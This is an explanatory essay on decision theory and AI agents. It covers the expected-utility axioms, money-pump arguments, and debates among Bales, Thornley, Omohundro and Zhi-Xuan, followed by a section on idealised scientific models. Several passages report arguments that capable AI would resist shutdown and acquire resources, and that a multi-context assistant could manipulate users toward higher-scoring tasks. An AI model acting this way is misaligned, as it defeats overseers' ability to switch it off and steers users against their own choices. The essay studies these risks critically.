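# Whether AI Agents Are Better Described as Expected-Utility Maximisers or as Collections of Partial Models

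## Preferences, utility functions and what it means to describe an agent

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on a goal and information about its surroundings. People are agents, and so, on many accounts, are animals, firms and a growing number of computer programs. Decision theory, the study of choice in philosophy and economics, usually describes an agent by its utility function, which assigns each possible result a number, its utility, that is higher the more the agent favours that result. An agent is an expected-utility maximiser if it picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each result by its probability.

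Much writing about advanced AI assumes that a capable AI agent will fit the description of an expected-utility maximiser, with one utility function covering what it pursues in every situation. The opposing view comes from the philosophy of science, where some philosophers have argued that certain complex things need several descriptions, each incomplete and partly false, that cannot be merged into one. If AI agents are like that, a single utility function will capture some of their behaviour and misdescribe the rest.

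Today the dispute is largely about language models. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word or word-fragment in a huge body of text, and then train to follow instructions, satisfy human preferences and solve problems in mathematics and programming. It acts as an agent when the software around it carries out what it writes, for instance by running code or opening web pages, and returns the results for it to use in its next step.

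Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The fifty outcomes included receiving a dollar, saving a hundred cats and a nuclear war. The plainest version of the test asked only for a comparison and a declared preference. In another version, the model had to write a Reddit post arguing for a position and declare its preference there. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more favourable to being in debt and to a crash in the US housing market when drafting the Reddit post than under the other framings, but its ordering of the fifty outcomes stayed broadly the same.

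Someone who believes in a single utility function can say that Claude has one ranking, which the Reddit task disturbs. The opposing view is that Claude has context-indexed preferences, meaning a separate ranking for each kind of situation. The task may instead have changed Claude's guess about what the user expects, and the experiment does not distinguish this from a change in preferences. Choosing among these readings requires an exact account of what a preference is and when a set of preferences can be represented by a utility function.

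### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

An outcome is one way things could turn out, described in enough detail to include whatever the agent cares about. A preference compares two options, A and B. An agent weakly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B, and strictly prefers A if it ranks A higher. If it ranks each at least as high as the other, it is indifferent between them.

Economists often treat a preference as a disposition to choose, so that preferring A to B just means being disposed to take A when both are on offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. Bales adopts the economists' account in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) because he aims to predict what AI systems will do, and it lets him stay neutral on whether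 they have mental states.

A lottery is an option whose result depends on chance. It gives each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Lotteries allow utilities to express more than a ranking. Suppose someone sending flowers for a friend's birthday prefers arrival on the day to arrival a day late, and late arrival to no arrival. Utilities of 1, 0.99 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do 1, 0.01 and 0, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether a late bouquet is nearly as good as a punctual one or nearly worthless.

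Averaging utilities is meaningless if they only rank outcomes, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. An even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged but raises the second average to 5, above the first. To measure the gaps in utility between outcomes, one has to ask which risks the agent would take to get from one to another, and the answers have to be consistent.

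### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated conditions under which an agent's preferences are consistent. The usual modern presentation has four.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A donor choosing between teaching two more people to read and helping two more people live to sixty may be unable to say that either is better. This need not be indifference. An indifferent donor would choose the first option if it taught a third person to read, but this donor may still be unable to decide. On the economists' reading of preference, the problem disappears whenever the agent is forced to choose. Trhlik and colleagues told the language models never to call the options equal or refuse to choose, which all but guaranteed completeness in that thin sense.

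*Transitivity* requires that if an agent ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, it also ranks C at least as high as A. A car buyer could break this rule by comparing each pair of cars on a different feature, preferring B to A for speed, C to B for safety, and A to C for looks. Some philosophers see nothing unreasonable in this, but John Broome argues that how desirable a fully described car is should not depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison changes what the buyer is getting, he says, the description of the option should include that change. A practical objection is that a trader could charge the buyer to trade from car to car around the cycle. Similar arguments appear in the case for expecting capable AI to maximise expected utility.

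*Continuity* requires that if an agent ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B for certain. For example, A could be gaining ten dollars, B no change and C death. Many people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, which carries a small chance of death, even though they would say that no chance of death is worth ten dollars.

*Independence* concerns mixtures. If someone prefers tea to coffee, they should also prefer a coin toss between tea and juice to a coin toss between coffee and juice, because both tosses give the same chance of juice. People often violate this principle, even though it seems hard to dispute when stated this way. The French economist Maurice Allais found the best-known case in the early 1950s. In the version below, an organiser draws one of a hundred tickets at random.

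| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1, because they would hate to end up with nothing when $2,400 was certain. They also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4, because they may well get nothing either way and the larger prize seems worth a little extra risk. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 35–100 (the last column), and so do gambles 3 and 4. On the remaining tickets, the first pair is identical to the second, so independence requires anyone who prefers gamble 2 to gamble 1 to prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3 as well.

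### What the theorem proves

Preferences that satisfy all four axioms are coherent preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries are coherent if and only if there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + … + *pₙu*(*oₙ*)

Here *o*₁ to *oₙ* are the possible outcomes of lottery *L*, and *p*₁ to *pₙ* are their probabilities. A result of this form is called a representation theorem because it shows that a set of numbers can faithfully represent a pattern of preferences.

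The Allais choices violate an axiom, and no utility function over the sums of money involved can represent them. Preferring gamble 2 to gamble 1 requires that 0.34*u*($2,400) be greater than 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0), while preferring gamble 3 to gamble 4 requires the reverse.

In the flower example, we can assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome, arrival on the day, and 0 to the worst, no arrival. Continuity guarantees that the sender is indifferent between a bouquet that arrives a day late and some lottery over these two outcomes. If that lottery has a 70% chance of flowers on the day and a 30% chance of none, the late bouquet has the same utility as the lottery, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

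Now the sender has to pick a courier. The fast one delivers on the day with probability 0.5, delivers a day late with probability 0.4, and loses the parcel with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.78. The careful one never loses a parcel, but delivers on the day with probability 0.2 and a day late with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, so a sender with coherent preferences picks the fast courier. If the point of indifference had been 80%, the late bouquet would have had a utility of 0.8 and the totals would have been 0.82 for the fast courier and 0.84 for the careful one, so the sender would have picked the careful one.

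The choice of 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. With 10 for the worst outcome and 30 for the best, the late bouquet gets 24, the fast courier 25.6 and the careful one 25.2, and the decision is the same. We can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant without changing any decision, much as we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The late bouquet sits 70% of the way from worst to best on either scale, but its utility divided by that of the best outcome is 0.7 on one scale and 0.8 on the other, so we can't learn anything about the sender from that ratio. To say that an agent values one thing three times as much as another, we must first justify a zero point. Trhlik and colleagues used the outcome in which nothing changes. Because the scale is arbitrary, we also can't conclude that two agents care equally just because each has a utility of 0.7.

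The theorem does not show that any real agent has coherent preferences. It also takes the probabilities as given, as in a real lottery, whereas a mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has to estimate the chance of bad weather herself. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to such cases in 1954. From a longer list of axioms, he derived both a utility function and a probability function, which theorists usually read as the agent's desires and beliefs.

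### Computing utilities and choosing as if one did

The claim that an agent maximises expected utility has a literal version and an as-if version. In the literal version, the agent contains a utility function and probabilities, calculates the expected utility of each action and takes the action with the highest. In the as-if version, the agent makes the choices that this calculation would recommend, however it arrives at them. For example, suppose two programs each choose a courier to deliver birthday flowers. One stores utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 for the possible outcomes and uses the delivery odds to calculate each courier's expected utility. The other looks up which courier to use in a long table that covers each combination of delivery odds. If their choices always agree, the same utility function describes both programs, even though only the first computes with it.

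The representation theorem supports only the as-if version. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, concludes that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it were maximising an expectation. Bales also uses the as-if version, because forecasting AI behaviour requires nothing stronger. When language models are trained by reinforcement learning, a method that scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward, the training process has an explicit objective. This does not establish the literal version, because, as Levine points out, the trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own goal, especially in settings unlike those in which it learned.

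The as-if version can have the opposite weakness of being too easy to satisfy. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and look for pairs of a goal and an imagined environment for which those responses would be optimal. Optimal means giving the highest probability of reaching the goal at least once, which is equivalent to maximising expected utility when success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. They prove that every system is optimal for some such pair. If the system is deterministic, there is even a pair for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. This pair is constructed by crediting the system with the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. The construction works on a thermostat, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would often help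 to explain a real agent.

A single utility function could still describe Claude if we followed Broome's advice to the car buyer and treated "owing $100, as stated in a Reddit post" and "owing $100, as stated in a direct answer" as different outcomes. The two rankings would then no longer conflict. But we could not use the function to predict what Claude prefers when it drafts a legal brief until someone had observed those preferences too. The as-if claim is substantial only if the describer fixes the list of outcomes beforehand and keeps it short enough to predict choices that nobody has yet observed.

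### Describing an agent and saying what it consists of

Asking for the best description of an agent's behaviour is different from asking what parts and processes the agent consists of. McGregor and colleagues build their framework around this distinction. An observer can explain a robot's movements by its internal states and mechanisms, or by a goal and some beliefs about its surroundings, and they stress that these are two explanations of the same behaviour rather than competing hypotheses. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called explaining behaviour by goals and beliefs the intentional stance and thought an observer may choose whether to adopt it.

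The two questions can have different answers. An economist may predict a firm's prices quite well by treating it as a single profit maximiser, even though its departments want different things. Conversely, a program might contain one explicit utility function and still choose incoherently. Levine notes that exact maximisation over all possible futures takes far too much computation, so a real program has to approximate, which could lead it to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

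The word "model" has three uses in this subject. A language model is the trained network that produces text. A scientific model is a simplified stand-in that people use to explain or predict a real system. An agent's world-model is its own account of how states of the world give rise to what it observes and how its actions change those states. Calling an AI agent a collection of partial models can therefore mean two things, either of which could be true without the other. It can mean that observers need several scientific models to describe the agent, each good for some situations, or that the agent itself works with several limited world-models.

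An agent's world-model also limits what an observer can learn about its goals from its behaviour. Levine imagines a pizza-delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. A drone with an accurate map and the goal of blocking the road would do the same. Any behaviour is compatible with many pairings of a world-model and a goal, and without further assumptions no amount of observation will identify the right one.

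## The argument that capable agents must behave as expected-utility maximisers

The best-known argument that advanced AI will have coherent preferences starts from the fact that incoherent choices can waste an agent's resources. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, unless their developers counteracted this tendency.

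Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles for ever, using up time and energy without reaching anywhere better. Competition from business rivals or other species penalises such patterns only when somebody is already exploiting them. A machine that can rewrite its own software could look for every possible weakness and remove it in advance, provided the repair did not take too many resources. Omohundro concluded that this process would end with the machine becoming an expected-utility maximiser. He expected even a chess-playing robot of this kind to resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off, and to take resources that it could use for more chess.

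Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, developed the argument in essays from 2015 and 2019. He compared an incoherent agent's behaviour to paying someone a cent to throw a switch and then another cent to throw it back. An early critique, *AI prediction case study 5*, objected that even if incoherent agents can be exploited, it does not directly follow that an AI will be driven to become coherent.

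Bales closes that gap by stating the argument with explicit premises. The first is that an agent whose preferences violate any of the four axioms is exploitable, meaning that it would accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. The second is that advanced AI, by which he means systems roughly as capable as people across science, business, politics and war, will not be exploitable. Together with the representation theorem, these premises imply that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. He adds a third premise, that knowing this would help us predict what such systems will do, because otherwise the conclusion would be of little use.

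### Money pumps

Philosophers call a series of trades that guarantees a loss a money pump. Suppose a car buyer prefers car B to car A, C to B, and A to C, and would pay a little over $100 for each of these changes. She owns car A and has $1,000 in the bank. A dealer offers her B in exchange for A and $100, then C for B and $100, and then A for C and $100. She accepts all three offers, and now has her original car and $700. If they continue, after ten trades she has car B and no money left.

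She falls into the trap because she considers each offer separately. If she knew the dealer would make only three offers, and would stop if she refused one, she could reason backwards. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending up with car A and $700. She would rather have car B and $900, so she should take the first offer and refuse the second. Philosophers therefore now discuss money-pump arguments meant to work against agents who know in advance every trade they will face. The most extensive set is in Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

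The Allais gambles can illustrate a similar money pump for independence. Suppose someone prefers gamble 3 to gamble 4, but would rather have $2,400 for certain than a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. She holds gamble 4, which pays $2,400 on tickets 1–34, and pays a dollar to swap it for gamble 3. The organiser draws a ticket and announces only whether it is one of the first 34. If it isn't, both gambles pay nothing and she has wasted her dollar. If it is, gamble 3 now gives her a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, so she pays a second dollar to swap back to a certain $2,400. Either way, she ends up poorer than if she had kept gamble 4. Like the car buyer, she could escape this simple version by looking ahead, in her case by refusing the first swap.

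### Continuity and the price of a penny

According to Bales, nobody has found a money pump for continuity, so the first premise is at best unsupported. The nearest thing is a pattern he calls quasi-exploitation. For example, suppose someone thinks $10 isn't worth any risk of death. She holds a lottery ticket that will almost certainly pay her $10 but carries a small risk of killing her, and a trader offers her $9.99 for it. She accepts, because she prefers $9.99 to nothing and prefers getting nothing to keeping the ticket. In effect, she has paid a penny to remove the risk, and she would have paid it however small the risk was.

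This person pays a penny to remove a risk that she cares about, though her way of valuing safety may seem odd. The car buyer, by contrast, ended up with the same car and less money.

Bales doubts that advanced AI would always avoid quasi-exploitation. An AI designed to promote well-being might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed price to remove any chance of it, however small. A swindler might try to exploit this by promising something of infinite value for £100. But the AI would have to compare the offer with other ways of using £100 to secure infinite value, and since the swindler may well be lying, the offer would probably not be the best option.

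One response is to drop continuity. Mathematicians have developed theories that don't assume it, including theories of agents that rank options on one scale and use a second scale only to break ties. Bales worries that theories with fewer axioms may rule out too little to be informative. Another response, which he thinks is worth taking seriously, is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. The theorist then attributes a utility function to the AI partly because it makes the mathematics easier, and no longer claims that the AI would lose money without one.

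### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Completeness matters more to the argument, because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume it. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, attacked the argument on this point. He noted that the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not mention losses or exploitation. The complete class theorem, also often cited, does concern choices that leave an agent needlessly worse off, but it assumes completeness.

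Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither to the other, and may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. Like the donor who could not choose between literacy and longer lives, this person is not indifferent. She has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such people. The owner of the egg can first swap it for the album. If she does, she can then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. Neither swap goes against her preferences, because a dollar is too little to settle the comparison between egg and album. If she makes both, she has the egg and is a dollar poorer.

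But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps. She can avoid doing so by following a rule Thornley offers, which is never to choose an option she ranks strictly below one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg for the album, she must refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference between those two, so keeping the album is no worse by her own standards.

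Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the coming choices. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a later choice between Y and Z. Since it looked ahead, at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. The rule would require the agent to act against its preferences only if it excluded Y as worse than X and left Z, while the agent preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned X down.

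John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, had earlier proposed a different rule, that such an agent should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. An agent following this rule avoids Chang's pump but misses some gains. If it could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it would refuse the first swap and so never gain the dollar.

A commenter found a flaw in Thornley's rule too. An agent might turn down X for a better gamble, lose, and then be offered something slightly worse than X but much better than what it now has. The original rule would make it refuse. Thornley amended the rule so that it applies only if the agent has not learned the result of any gamble in the meantime.

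Gustafsson replies to this whole strategy in his book. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the egg is gone, swapping the album for the egg minus a dollar cannot be irrational just because the egg was once available. But making both swaps is irrational, so the first must be the mistake. From this he derives a general requirement to keep the egg whenever giving it up leads to a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. He uses that requirement to build a pump in which the agent's preferences compel it to take a loss at every step.

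Thornley answers that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while the argument about AI concerns what AI systems will do. An AI that follows the rule takes its past choices into account, whether or not Gustafsson would call that rational. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that the existence of such rules is a reason to doubt Gustafsson's principle itself. That seems right for predicting AI systems, because a program can easily record what it has turned down. The record uses memory, though, and one commenter asked whether the agent could put that memory to better use.

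Other commenters argued that gaps in an agent's preferences don't show in its behaviour, which is what decision theory is about. An agent that sticks to its past choices may look as if its preferences were complete. Thornley replied that if an agent swaps the egg for the album and then keeps the album, we learn only that it does not strictly prefer the egg. It may not value the two equally, and further offers could show this. He conceded that each choice under the rule removes some freedom. After choosing the egg over the album, the agent must act as if it preferred the egg to the album minus a dollar, though it may still have no preference between the egg and the album plus a dollar. After a wide enough variety of choices, it would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but that could take a very long time or never happen.

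Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose of describing how AI systems behave. He takes Thornley, by contrast, to be asking whether they will actually decide by maximising expected utility. But a gap in an agent's preferences can also show in its behaviour. If the options are made slightly better or worse over repeated choices, the agent can choose in a pattern that indifference would not produce. So even a theorist who looks only at behaviour needs an argument for completeness, and that argument depends on the AI not using a rule like Thornley's.

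Gaps also weaken the case for transitivity. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending up two pennies poorer than if it had taken A at once. Thornley replied that an agent that looked ahead would foresee this and choose A. The commenter who raised the case pointed out that such an agent would even pay a penny for A to avoid the later offers, although it might have taken C if those offers didn't exist. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but noted that the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had. He added that he had become less sure that it is reasonable to assume an AI knows its future trades. Without that assumption, the agent can lose money through these trades, which may be a reason to expect transitivity.

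### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

The case for Bales's second premise is that developers, market competition and AI systems themselves will all push strongly towards more capable AI. If exploitability makes a system less capable, this pressure should remove it. Bales finds some force in this, but points to successful organisations that are exploitable. Company boards, for example, face fierce competition and often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each ranking is transitive, but majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still vote, presumably because few people exploit such cycles or because the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

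An exploitable pattern in an agent's preferences does little harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means. For example, a trader could exploit an AI's cyclic preferences about a rare mineral only with a supply of the mineral. Coherence also doesn't protect against the ways people usually take advantage of each other. A perfectly coherent investor can still lose money to a fraudster or to someone who understands the market better. Developers might therefore protect an AI better by improving its financial reasoning than by removing the last inconsistencies from its preferences. Bales admits that AI systems may face dangers that people do not, such as an adversary who obtains their source code and searches it for weaknesses.

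Full coherence may also take too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by the economist Modibo Camara, who showed that agents can feasibly compute coherent choices for certain simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. In those cases, an agent can either approximately maximise its original utility function or satisfy the axioms, with results that may be far from the best by that function. As Bales points out, this does not refute the second premise. An AI could describe the world more coarsely, which makes the calculation easier, or use shortcuts that come close to maximising expected utility. But an AI might reasonably accept some incoherence to save computation or get better results if nobody is likely to exploit it.

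Bales's last objection applies to Omohundro's picture of a machine that repairs itself. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it must leave out one of these preferences, and the successor might then prefer A to C. The first AI prefers C to A, so it would expect such a successor to spend resources on making things worse by getting A instead of C. If the first AI cares about outcomes regardless of which system causes them, it has a reason to leave the cycle in place.

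Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He instead offers the weaker premise that concern about exploitation will push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Experiments are needed to determine whether training has this effect on real systems.

### From a utility function to a prediction

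Bales rejects the third premise as it stands, because any behaviour fits some utility function if the describer can choose the function freely. To predict behaviour, we need to know something about which utility functions the AI is likely to have. Bales suggests two ways to find out. One is to study today's training techniques, assuming that developers will build advanced AI with methods developed from them. The other is to look for general reasons to expect some utility functions over others, such as a tendency for successful agents to have simple ones.

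Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources if its utility is the number of games it ever wins, with no limit on when or where. If its utility depends only on winning the current game, it still maximises expected utility but has no reason to care whether its owner switches it off afterwards. The alarming predictions depend on the unlimited goal, and the four axioms give no reason to expect the robot to have such a goal.

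Once we know that much about an AI's goals, we may learn more from those goals than from the mathematics of expected utility. Bales argues that theorists should stop looking for a single true model of advanced AI and instead use several, including expected-utility theory and a looser notion of goal-directedness, each of which supplies some evidence. Game theory could describe how AI systems interact with people, institutions and each other. Another candidate is predictive processing, a cognitive-science theory according to which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects its errors. Bales expects these models, even together, to be "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty".

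Bales uses several models because nobody knows what future AI will be like. A single utility function could still turn out to describe a particular AI very well. His claims also leave open what the AI is made of, since they concern only as-if maximisation.

### Locally coherent preferences as a design choice

If capable agents need not be expected-utility maximisers, developers can decide whether to build one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons to consider alternatives. The first is that people often have gaps in their preferences, and an AI that must rank everything may push them towards careers or social arrangements they have not decided they want. The second is safety, because theorists have shown that maximisers of many utility functions with no time limit tend to seek power and avoid shutdown.

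Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose AI systems that resemble tools. People use a tool for a particular job and do not expect it to affect anything else. Within that job, they are usually willing to trade one value against another, such as the price of groceries against their quality, so a utility function can represent what they want. An AI is locally coherent if its preferences are coherent within each context, even if no single utility function covers every context. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues counted most existing AI systems as tools because their computation is limited and they do not represent themselves or their surroundings. A general-purpose assistant that works across many contexts and understands its place in the world needs more careful design.

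An obvious design gives the assistant a separate scoring rule for each context. If *R*(*s*, *c*) is the score for reaching situation *s* in context *c*, the assistant could maximise its total over time:

*U* = *R*(*s*₁, *c*₁) + *R*(*s*₂, *c*₂) + … + *R*(*s_T*, *c_T*)

An assistant that adds up its scores across contexts has a reason to manipulate the context. Suppose it can score 10 for booking a holiday but only 4 for completing a tax return. It gains 6 points each time it persuades a user to ask for a holiday booking instead of a tax return. The assistant has a different goal in each context, but a single utility function still describes it because it adds up the scores. Context-indexed preferences therefore do not by themselves rule out a single utility function, since it also matters whether the agent compares results across contexts.

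Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour an alternative that builds on Thornley's later work on AI systems that do not resist shutdown. Under this approach, an assistant has complete preferences only among courses of events in which the same contexts occur in the same order and at the same times. If the user wants a tax return in the morning and a holiday booking in the afternoon, the assistant ranks the different ways of doing those two jobs, but it has a preferential gap between any such day and a day with two holiday bookings. A gap works better than indifference because an indifferent assistant would start steering the user towards one schedule as soon as that schedule scored slightly higher.

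Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to build such preferences at scale. Thornley and co-authors have described a training method for the shutdown case, but it may not work for changes of context. The assistant would also need protection from money pumps. If it used Thornley's rule, the options it had turned down could gradually force it to act as if it did compare schedules, which would undermine the design. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim that incompleteness is necessary for safety. Developers could instead limit powerful systems to narrow jobs, or build a globally coherent agent that remains uncertain about which utility function to maximise.

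### What a defender can still claim

Yudkowsky's thesis is more cautious than the argument Bales attacks. He holds that strong enough optimisation should remove any incoherence that is easy to compute and therefore predictable by people. An observer should then be unable to point in advance to a specific mistake that the AI will make. The AI could still be incoherent in situations that never arise, or in ways too complicated for anyone to find. The objection that full coherence takes too much computation therefore has little force against this thesis, which is close to the weaker premise that Bales accepts. The case for the thesis is strongest for errors like the car buyer's, which are easy to notice and could cost her everything she has.

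A defender can also give up completeness and keep much of the theory. One commenter on Thornley's post suggested describing an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, as if it picked one at random before a series of choices and then followed it. The agent strictly prefers A to B only if every function in the set ranks A higher. Thornley thought this roughly matched a known theorem. Such an agent still chooses in an orderly way, and one could read the functions as belonging to different parts of it. But a defender who takes this route concedes that no single utility function captures the agent's preferences.

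Another commenter suggested that expected-utility maximisers may be a simple and natural kind of agent, so developers who try to build the most powerful system they can will probably end up with something close to one. Thornley agreed that this could well be right, but he was mainly arguing against the claim that a powerful agent which starts out with incomplete preferences will probably turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser to avoid losses. Omohundro's argument depends on that claim, but an agent that can avoid those losses by remembering which options it has turned down does not need to change.

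## Scientific models that are useful because they distort

Even if capable agents need not be expected-utility maximisers, it may be useful to describe them as if they were. Scientists often rely on models they know are false. To tell when this is reasonable, we need to know why false models work and how far we can trust them.

A scientific model can differ from its target, the thing it represents, in two ways. Abstraction leaves something out, as when a physicist's model of a pendulum omits the colour of the weight. Idealisation adds something false, such as a string with no mass. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion, so mistakes don't count.

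### The pendulum formula

Gravity pulls a pendulum back towards its lowest point with a strength proportional to sin θ, where θ is the pendulum's angle from the vertical. The resulting equation of motion has no solution in simple functions, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ itself, measured in radians. This gives a short formula for the period, the time the pendulum takes to swing out and back:

*T*₀ = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

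Here *L* is the length of the pendulum and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The replacement is false at every angle except zero. The error is small at 5 degrees, where θ is 0.0873 radians and sin θ is 0.0872, but large at 90 degrees, where θ is 1.57 radians and sin θ is 1. The replacement overstates the pull on wide swings, so the formula gives too short a period.

A computer can calculate the true period *T* as accurately as anyone likes. For a pendulum that starts at angle θ₀,

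*T*/*T*₀ = 1 + θ₀²/16 + further terms that matter only for wide swings

With a starting angle of 5 degrees, the second term is 0.0873²/16, or about 0.0005, so the true period is about 0.05% longer than the formula gives. At 90 degrees it is 18% longer.

Lima and Arun (2006), in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, calculate that the small-angle formula's error passes 0.1% at about 7 degrees and 0.5% at about 16. A student timing a pendulum with a stopwatch typically has an error of 0.1% too, so the formula is accurate enough for her if the swings stay below 7 degrees. A clockmaker needs more accuracy. If he used the formula to choose the length of a pendulum that swings 5 degrees to each side, his clock would lose about 41 seconds a day. Adding the θ₀²/16 term, a correction that dates from 1749, still doesn't make the formula exact, but it keeps the error below 0.1%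 up to 41 degrees.

### Generality, realism and precision

Physicists know where the pendulum formula holds because they can compare it with an exact equation, but biologists have no such equation for a forest or a fishery. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, asked how to model populations whose numbers, genes and surroundings all change together. A faithful model might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of quantities, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers of the time could not solve such equations, and Levins thought the solutions would mean nothing to people anyway.

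Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins claimed that no model can maximise generality, realism and precision at the same time. A general model covers many systems, a realistic one has assumptions close to what actually happens, and a precise one gives exact predictions. Many fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring whatever affected one species over a short period and making exact predictions for it. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, using neat equations for predators and prey that left out time lags and the animals' physical condition. Levins preferred to give up precision. He might predict that species in one kind of environment would be more specialised than in another, but not by how much.

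Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, replied that a single change can improve a model in every respect. For example, the equation d*N*/d*t* = *rN* describes a population of size *N* with growth rate *r*. Adding a term for crowding gives d*N*/d*t* = *rN* + α*N*². The longer equation applies to crowded populations as well as to everything the shorter one covers, because α can be zero. It also includes another real influence on growth, and a biologist who has measured *r* and α can still derive exact predictions from it.

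In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) answered that he had never denied this. He argued that a poor model can be improved in all three respects, but once a model is about as good as current knowledge allows, improving it in one respect usually makes it worse in another. He asked why anyone would stop adding terms to a model if extra terms always helped.

He also disputed the example. Mathematically, zero is just one possible value of α, but in biology a value of zero makes a difference in kind. If *r* is 0.1 and α is −0.0001, the population settles at 1,000, whereas if α is zero it grows for ever. A biologist who includes the term has to find out whether crowding matters in each population and then measure its effect. Extra detail also doesn't always make a model more realistic. The statement that plants need nutrients is vague but true. If a biologist replaces "nutrients" with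 zinc and magnesium, the omission of nitrogen, which was harmless before, becomes a serious misrepresentation.

Levins's claim survives as one about practice, which is how Odenbaugh defends it in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003). Nobody has proved that the three aims must always conflict, but researchers with limited time, data and understanding generally have to choose between them. How realistic an assumption is also depends on the question. Early geneticists knew that environments change, but they could assume a constant one because they were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. Selection that varies between two strengths has an effect between those of the two strengths held constant. The same assumption is useless for asking whether a changing environment reduces genetic variety.

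Levins guarded against false assumptions by building several models that shared a core assumption but simplified everything else differently. If they all led to the same result, it probably came from the core assumption. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, three quite different models implied that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. By contrast, a standard growth equation implies that faster-breeding species have smaller average populations, because their numbers also fall faster when conditions get worse. Adding predators to the model can reverse this result, so Levins did not accept it as a biological fact.

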